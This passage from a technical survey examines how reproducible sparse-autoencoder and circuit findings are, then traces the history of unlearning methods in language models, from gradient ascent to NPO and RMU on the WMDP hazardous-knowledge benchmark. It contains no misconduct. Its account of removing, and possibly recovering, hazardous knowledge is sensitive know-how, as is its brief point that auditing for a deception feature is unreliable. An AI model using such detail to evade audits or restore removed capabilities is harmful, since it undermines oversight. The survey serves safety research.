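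Most academic groups still lack the computing power to train full sets of dictionaries. At the speed reported for Gemma Scope, training 126 dictionaries for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or nearly three years on one chip, not counting extra runs to find good settings. Lieberum and colleagues gave this computing requirement as a reason for releasing the suite. Groups can download the dictionaries for free if they study the models Google chose, but a group that wants cross-layer transcoders for a large chat model, or dictionaries for a model outside the published suites, still has to find the computing power. Companies can also apply their tools to models whose weights they don't share.

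## Can the results be reproduced?

Researchers who download published tools avoid most of the cost of building them, but they may not get the published results. They can check a result by repeating the same analysis on the same model, by changing the random seed or the sample of prompts, or by moving to another model. Many findings about model internals change noticeably under these checks, and very few researchers have run them on instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters or more.

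### Repeating the same analysis

Even loading a published dictionary can go wrong. When Luo and colleagues compared SAE features with steering on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they used a dictionary from Llama Scope. The release includes a threshold for the features and a normalisation for the activations, but the library they used (sae_lens, version 6.44.2) did not apply either automatically. They had to add three steps by hand:

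- They rescaled the activation vectors to an expected length of √4,096, or 64.
- They left the start-of-text token out of the statistics for this rescaling, because its activation vector is abnormally long.
- They applied the threshold of 0.3555 to the feature activations before rebuilding the vector.

Leaving out any of these steps gave meaningless feature activations. A researcher who missed one might wrongly conclude that a method which worked on Gemma does not work on Llama.

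Even when researchers load everything correctly, they can get different scores for the same circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 small circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap between the right and wrong names when they replaced the heads outside it with their average outputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the circuit again with other reasonable procedures. Replacing single connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using values from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered it, as did replacing values at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

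Even the order of the arithmetic matters. If $g$ is the gap between the two names' logits, there are two natural ways to average over prompts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}(g_{\text{circuit}})}{\mathrm{mean}(g_{\text{model}})} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{mean}\!\left(\frac{g_{\text{circuit}}}{g_{\text{model}}}\right)$$

Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first formula divides the circuit's average gap by the model's average gap, which gives 89%. The second divides the circuit's gap by the model's on each prompt and then averages the results, which gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first formula, which gives lower scores for their circuit.

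Some of these disagreements arise because the procedures test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built to calculate the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. So the connection belongs in the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search algorithms they tested found exactly that circuit.

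### Another random seed

If an SAE finds the features that the model really uses, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors and between the two decoder vectors.

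Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

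Earlier results on GPT-2 small were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that this work used smaller dictionaries and the original SAE design, which they also found to be more stable than the newer TopK design. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so those SAEs can't be used to compare seeds.

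In the largest follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (June 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder vector. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 8–10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these rarely reproduced features at first, but the share levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

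Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable features because they are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable features were more often about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Stable features more often responded to phrases such as "so as to" or to groups of related words.

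Taken together, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. If a model represents several concepts within a single plane, an SAE can describe that plane using many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. In artificial data built this way, features within a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost every time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

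### Controls with random weights

A feature can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was clearest in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones.

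This can happen because even a random model usually gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and the description "responds to the word *tank*" is easy to confirm. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. Features from the random copies also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. High description scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

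Checking whether features stay stable when the seed changes is a better test than scoring their descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score highly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at its random starting values. In a milder version, each decoder vector could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. The table compares this milder version with a fully trained SAE, using scores averaged over three seeds.

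| Test | Gemma 2 2B, trained | Gemma 2 2B, near random start | Llama 3 8B, trained | Llama 3 8B, near random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
| detecting a concept with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.533 | 0.519 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Across all their comparisons, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 concept tests and 20 of 30 editing tests. A vector can also change considerably while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8, since 36% of its squared length can lie in new directions. The editing result for Llama is also hard to interpret, because the score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An unedited model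 would therefore score about 0.5, and neither Llama SAE did much better.

Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these tests are a poor way to tell whether an SAE has found the right features. This conclusion also held in artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

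### Another sample of prompts

Circuit searches usually score each connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections that rank highest. A different sample can push a connection above or below the cut-off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this matters for the gradient-based searches that are now common. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with replacement, and searched for the circuit each time. To compare two circuits with connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index:

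$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

When prompts were drawn with replacement, the average overlap score between circuits was 0.56 across three models and three simple tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. The score was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Drawing with replacement may be a harsher test because it repeats some prompts and usually leaves out over a third.

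The choice of settings had an even larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, two versions of the search on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, three of them shared. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so neither matched the model clearly better. On the John-and-Mary task, the circuits for the same model disagreed with it on roughly 70–80% of prompts, so some of the instability may come from searches that failed to find a good circuit.

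More data would reduce sampling noise, but it would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that this can happen in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In networks trained on simple logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could pass the causal tests. Nobody can run such a complete search on a language model, so it is unclear how much of the variation in larger models has this cause.

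*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a search method that substantially reduces the variation between samples. It attributes the variation between phrasings to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different sentence templates. If so, a circuit found with one template may not explain the task in general. It treats large differences in faithfulness between individual prompts as less of a concern, arguing that the worst scores often come from how researchers define the measure. The scores of tens of thousands of per cent that Miller and colleagues saw on a few prompts fit this explanation, since dividing by a gap close to zero can easily produce such numbers.

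### Another model, and the effect of size

Differences between models are hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary within one model. For example, the CodeLlama-13B circuits for instructions and for worked examples overlapped only partly. We would need to know how many connections two searches for the same circuit share to tell whether the differences reflect two mechanisms. The same problem affects comparisons between GPT-2 small and a chat model.

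The table shows how far researchers have measured each kind of instability.

| What varies | Largest model tested | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features across seeds | Llama 3 8B | unclear |
| SAE scores on trained and random models | Pythia 6.9B | the gap narrows in larger models |
| SAE scores with partly random SAEs | Llama 3 8B | similar pattern at 2 and 8 billion parameters |
| circuits across samples of prompts | Llama 3.2 1B | less stable than GPT-2 small |
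| faithfulness across replacement methods | Pythia 2.8B | not measured |

Two studies of how SAE features vary with the random seed got different results for larger models, and neither isolates the effect of model size. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds on Llama 3 8B than on smaller models, but the Llama SAEs also had more features, and larger dictionaries overlap less even on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features for both models and found that a smaller share were unstable in Gemma 2 2B (0.5–4%, depending on the layer) than in GPT-2 small (3–22%). However, that dictionary is 21 times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream and only 7 times as wide as Gemma's.

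Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, and that instruction tuning made little difference. This is a useful warning, but Llama 3.2 1B is well below 7 billion parameters and also differs from GPT-2 small in architecture and training. None of the studies in the table tested an instruction-tuned model of 7 billion parameters or more. Luo and colleagues repeated their main refusal experiments on six random splits of the prompts, including on Gemma 2 9B, but used only one SAE for each model. It is therefore still unknown whether SAE features or circuits become less stable in large chat models.

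### Who can repeat the experiments?

Researchers outside Google DeepMind cannot repeat the multiple-choice study on Chinchilla, because the company has not released the model's weights. The same is true of Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and its natural language autoencoders for Claude Opus 4.6. Others can use published code to test the same methods on open models, but if the results differ, they cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models work differently.

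Hardware is the main obstacle to reproducing results on large open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs such models on shared machines. Researchers write an experiment with NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values, and send it to the service. This lets a university group repeat an activation patching experiment on an open model too large for its own computers, but it does not help with closed models.

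### Proposed standards

In a 2026 paper at a major machine learning conference, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes when they resample the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. Their own average was 0.56. They also recommend testing other settings and other ways of altering the prompts.

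Resampling can take little compute if researchers save each connection's score on every prompt. They can then average the saved scores for each new sample without running the model again. For Llama 3 8B, with about 543,000 connections and 100 prompts, the scores would take up roughly 220 megabytes. Researchers would need new runs only to check the faithfulness of the resulting circuits.

For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three partly random versions on the same data and comparing all of them on every test used to support the design, preferably with several seeds. Each of their training runs took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so a second seed is practical for a single layer, but repeating a whole suite would take much more compute.

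The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, with five dimensions and a protocol that combines them. Its code notebooks reproduce key findings from the methods it covers, which should make it easier to repeat known results and catch errors like the one with Llama Scope. Researchers would still have to change the seed, the prompts or the model to find out how far a result generalizes.

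### Can an unstable explanation still be useful?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a practical way to divide up the activation space, without assuming that they are the model's true units. Two SAEs could divide it differently and both help a researcher detect harmful requests or notice a flaw in a dataset. The features would then be judged by whether predictions based on them hold on new data. The finding that unstable features cover the same region in each run supports this view, because the information may be present even when individual features differ.

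This is a good defence of using SAEs to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. It works less well when safety depends on having a complete list of features. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to show, for example, that the model would never lie. An auditor who found no deception feature in one dictionary could not draw that conclusion, because a dictionary trained with a different seed might contain one.

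Circuits raise a similar problem when developers want to change a model. The two later-year circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct predicted the model's answers about equally well. But a developer who wanted to remove the behaviour would cut almost entirely different connections depending on which circuit they used. They could not tell from the accuracy of the predictions which cut would work, so they would have to try both and measure the result.

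## How did unlearning move from small models to instruction-tuned ones?

Researchers can test an unlearning method without understanding how the model works, because they can change the model and measure what it still does. Ideally, the changed model would behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, the data it is meant to forget. Retraining a large model without that data would achieve this but costs far too much, so researchers look for cheaper approximations. The early attempts, in 2022 and 2023, used base models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. By early 2024, the best-known new methods started on chat models with about 7 billion.

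### Gradient ascent on memorised text

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* reverses the adjustment on the forget set, making its text less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of base models from EleutherAI. They wanted to let developers remove a person's private data on request without retraining the model.

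The forget set contained 200-token passages that are fairly easy to extract from models trained on them. The researchers used two measures of memorisation. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given all the preceding text. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token runs in the model's continuation that also appear in the real one. A passage counted as forgotten once both scores fell below the model's average on text it was not trained on. For the largest model, this meant lowering memorisation accuracy from 93% to 34% and extraction likelihood from 70% to 5.5%.

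The table shows the effect of forgetting 32 passages at once.

| Parameters | Passes over the forget set | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | Average dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.2 | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The larger models forgot faster and lost less of their general ability, which suggested that gradient ascent would work even better at 7 billion parameters. But forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, although forgetting the same passages in four successive groups of 32 did almost no damage. The damage also depended on the kind of text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, forgetting eight passages from company emails lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from patents lowered it by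 4.5.

### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, wanted to remove a behaviour instead of particular passages. They first trained GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, on highly toxic online comments. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a *task vector*. (Researchers use the same name for the activation vectors in the section on steering, but this one is a change in the weights.) If $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ for the weights after training on toxic text, the edited model is

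$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

The edit moves the model away from toxicity, in the direction opposite to the change made by toxic training. The researchers chose the edit's strength, $\lambda$, by testing several values on separate data.

An automatic classifier rated 4.8% of the model's outputs as toxic before the edit and 0.8% after it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia text. A random change of the same size had no effect on toxicity. Gradient ascent on the toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

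### Cutting 12 connections in GPT-2 small

*Circuit Breaking* came closer to mechanistic interpretability. Li, Davies and Nadeau looked for a small set of connections in GPT-2 small whose removal would make the model less toxic. They gave each of the 11,611 connections an adjustable number between 0 and 1, as Edge Pruning later did in CodeLlama-13B. A value of 0 replaces what the connection carries with either zero or the average output of the component it comes from. All the numbers start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts them, while the model's own weights stay fixed, to minimise

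$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{toxic}} + \lambda_t R$$

The first term is the prediction error on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The second rewards prediction error on highly toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and $\alpha$ was 0.2 for the 12-connection version. The third penalises cuts, and its weight $\lambda_t$ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that reduce the behaviour and then drops the unnecessary ones. At the end, the researchers round each number to 0 or 1 and keep the cut connections disabled whenever the model runs. Edge Pruning had the opposite aim, to keep as few connections as possible while preserving a behaviour.

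The table compares the results with those of three alternatives. Fine-tuning here means training all the weights on the first two terms of the loss. The last two columns give prediction error on ordinary text, which Li, Davies and Nadeau call incoherence.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Average toxicity | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Error on ordinary text | Error on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
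|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut (zero) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut (average) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| task-vector subtraction | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The 12 cuts barely reduced coherence, but they lowered average toxicity by only 28%. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity without harming the model's performance on ordinary text. However, it made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage, so someone who quoted an insult and then asked about something else might get nonsense.

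The cuts were also much less effective by the paper's own definition of removing a behaviour, which requires the model to predict toxic text badly. Error on toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84. The edited models wrote less toxic text but could predict it about as well as before. The paper presents the results as preliminary.

### Pruning neurons, from GPT-2 to Llama 2

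Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove whole neurons. They give each neuron $n$ a score,

$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\mathrm{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\mathrm{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, so it goes before a neuron that is equally active on both. In the main experiments, they delete the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculate the scores and repeat. Recalculating helps because other neurons may take over the work of the deleted ones.

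They tested this *selective pruning* mainly by making base models of up to 6.9 billion parameters worse at code. In OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When the reduction on code was about 80%, the reduction on general text was 20%. The two abilities were harder to separate in smaller models and in Pythia, which EleutherAI trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random neurons during training.

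Pochinkov and Schoots also repeated Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity test. In GPT-2 Large, pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons (entries in the heads' internal outputs) reduced toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%. In Llama 2 7B, pruning 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 33.6% to 33.0%.

In one rare case, the same researchers tried one unlearning method on both GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and both the technique and the measured effect transferred. But the evidence is thin. Llama was less toxic than GPT-2, so the researchers used a different prompt, and even then only about 15 in 1,000 of its outputs were toxic before unlearning. It was also a base model, not an instruction-tuned one. The researchers did not test whether a little retraining would bring the toxicity back, because they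 considered retraining too expensive.

### Harry Potter and a Llama 2 chat model

In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers tried to make a chat model forget a whole series of books. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked mainly on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They found that gradient ascent did not give promising results and explained why with two examples:

- The books contain sentences such as "Hello. My name is Harry." Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there teaches it to forget what "my name is" means.
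- If the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will simply name Hermione, the other one.

They decided that the model needed something else to say, namely the word that a model that had never read the books would have predicted. To estimate it, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to mention Harry Potter. They then compared the logits of the two models:

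$$v_{\mathrm{generic}} = v_{\mathrm{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - v_{\mathrm{base}})$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the logits only of words that extra training on the books made more likely. Suppose the logit of "Ron" is 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced copy, while the logit of "her" goes from 6 to 5.5. With $\alpha = 5$, the value the researchers used, "Ron" falls to 0 and "her" stays at 6, so "her" becomes the new target.

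This was not enough, because the original model often already gave a name such a high probability that further training made little difference. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 expressions from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They ran the original model on the text with the substitutes, used its predictions in place of $v_{\mathrm{base}}$ and lowered them with the formula above. They then trained the chat model to make these generic predictions on the original books. This took about one GPU hour, compared with more than 184,000 to train Llama 2 7B.

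Eldan and Russinovich tested the result with 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and had GPT-4 classify the answers. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on seven common benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Some knowledge remained. For example, the model still completed a sentence with "Mudblood", an insult from the books. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that cleverer questioning might reveal more, and they released the model so that others could try.

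They also applied the method to Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and reported very similar results without giving figures. The method therefore worked at two model sizes, but its success may depend on the text being unlearned. Harry Potter is full of unusual names that are easy to replace. The researchers doubted that the method would work as well on textbooks, whose ideas don't have such distinctive names.

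### A benchmark of invented authors

Nobody knew how Llama 2 would have behaved if it had never been trained on Harry Potter, so there was no correct result to compare an unlearned model with. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solved this by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and the team trained models on all of them. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%) and remember the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the team could train a reference model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten.

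For each question, TOFU compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the reworded correct answer}}$$

Both probabilities are adjusted for length. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and the reference model. The test's p-value is called *forget quality*. A value below 0.05 means that unlearning has left a detectable difference between the two models. A second score, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine measures of performance on the other fictional authors, real authors and general facts, so a very low score on one measure greatly reduces it.

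The team tried four methods on Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, and all of them failed on both. Even when the models had to forget only two fictional authors, no method scored above 0.001 for forget quality on Phi-1.5 or 0.01 on Llama. With larger forget sets, some runs scored high but ruined the model. One unlearned version of Llama answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". The damage also spread to related knowledge. In one run, performance fell most on the remaining fictional authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

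The paper describes its Llama model only as Llama 2 7B. According to *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which uses the fine-tuned model the team released, it is the chat version.

### Why gradient ascent has no floor

One of the four methods was gradient ascent with a retain term, also called *gradient difference*. If $L$ is the average prediction error, training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

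The second term is meant to keep the model useful, and adding it worked better than gradient ascent alone. But prediction error has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the first term indefinitely.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a replacement for the first term. They started from direct preference optimisation, the training method in the toxicity studies, and dropped the preferred answer. The result, known as NPO, is

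$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the answer to be forgotten, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are again the probabilities that the model in training and its frozen copy give to it. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

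$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows what happens as training makes the answer less likely.

| Probability of the answer | Gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | Weight on the NPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | −7.60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

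The gradient-ascent loss falls by another 2.3 each time the answer becomes ten times less likely, even if the model stopped giving that answer long ago. NPO's loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model forgets the answer. Adding a retain term to gradient ascent does not give the total loss a lower limit. Between the first and last rows, the forget term falls by 6.9, so the total loss would still fall if the retain loss rose by 5, which would make the correct answers in the retain set about 150 times less likely.

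The value of $\beta$ determines how soon NPO's updates shrink. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight in the last row would still be 0.67, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple classifier, the parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

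The next test of NPO used TOFU and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step, then quickly got worse. A developer could stop training at the best step, but that step varied from case to case without a clear pattern. NPO's forget quality levelled off instead of falling. With a retain term, NPO was the only method to pass the 0.05 forget-quality threshold for 20 authors while keeping the model useful. With a heavier retain term, it could make the model forget as many as 90% of the authors.

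The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while the forget term removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent but wrong reply, as the reference model would.

NPO damages a model less than gradient ascent does, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly on Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how much damage a developer will accept.

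### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

Developers who worry about biological weapons want to remove a field of knowledge from a model, but they rarely have a list of every document it learned from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures such knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, though other papers that use the benchmark count 3,668. The questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, because publishing the dangerous kind would help attackers. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on these questions but not on general tests such as MMLU.

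The team's own method takes an idea from steering. It trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move in a chosen direction, while those on harmless text stay the same. Li, Pan and colleagues first called it CUT, but it became known in a revised form as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{frozen}} \rVert^2$$

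Here $h_\theta$ is the activation vector at one layer for a token of text, and $h_{\mathrm{frozen}}$ is the corresponding vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a large constant. The first term scrambles the activations that later layers receive when the model processes text about, for example, growing viruses. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero. This prevents the runaway loss of gradient ascent, which NPO avoids in a different way. RMU changes weights in only three layers.

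The main test of RMU used Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell by about one point. Results were similar on two larger chat models, Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B. The measured effect therefore held across a wide range of sizes, but all three models were already large enough to answer such questions well.

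### What changed besides size

The table sets out the methods and benchmarks in rough order of appearance.

| Method or benchmark | Models | Type | Target | Test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent (2022) | GPT-Neo, 125 million to 2.7 billion | base | memorised passages | whether the model reproduces the passage |
| task-vector subtraction (2022) | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | base | toxicity | share of outputs rated toxic |
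| *Circuit Breaking* (2023) | GPT-2 small, 124 million | base | toxicity | toxicity of outputs, error on toxic text |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion; Llama 2 7B | base; chat | a series of books | answers to 300 prompts, word probabilities |
| TOFU (2024) | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion; Llama 2 7B | base; chat | fictional authors | comparison with a model that never saw them |
| selective pruning (2024) | GPT-2 Large; OPT, Galactica and Pythia up to 6.9 billion; Llama 2 7B | base | coding, toxicity | accuracy on code, share of outputs rated toxic |
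| RMU and WMDP (2024) | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral 8x7B | chat | hazardous knowledge | multiple-choice accuracy |
| NPO (2024) | Llama 2 7B | chat | fictional authors | same as TOFU |

The targets and tests changed as the models grew. The GPT-2 studies tried to suppress a way of writing, and the GPT-Neo study tried to erase exact strings. WMDP concerns facts that a model can express in many ways and may have learned from documents outside the forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unlearning methods struggle when they don't have all the relevant training data.

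WMDP would have been useless on the older models. It measures unlearning as a drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy that starts at chance can't drop meaningfully. The two smaller Chinchilla models, for example, barely beat guessing on such questions. The test therefore only works on a model that can already answer them, which in practice has usually been an instruction-tuned one.

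Each kind of test can also mislead. A toxicity score depends on the prompts and the classifier. TOFU's comparison with a reference model is stricter, but it is only possible with an artificial task. A low WMDP score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it can no longer handle questions on the subject. To tell which, researchers need to test whether the knowledge can be recovered.

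Because of these changes, the success of gradient ascent on GPT-Neo and its failure on Llama 2 don't show that unlearning is harder in larger models. Jang and colleagues found that it was easier in larger models when they varied only size. TOFU's forget sets contain 40 to 400 question-and-answer pairs, so they may be more like the set of 128 passages, which damaged GPT-Neo at every size when unlearned.

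### Unlearning in 2026

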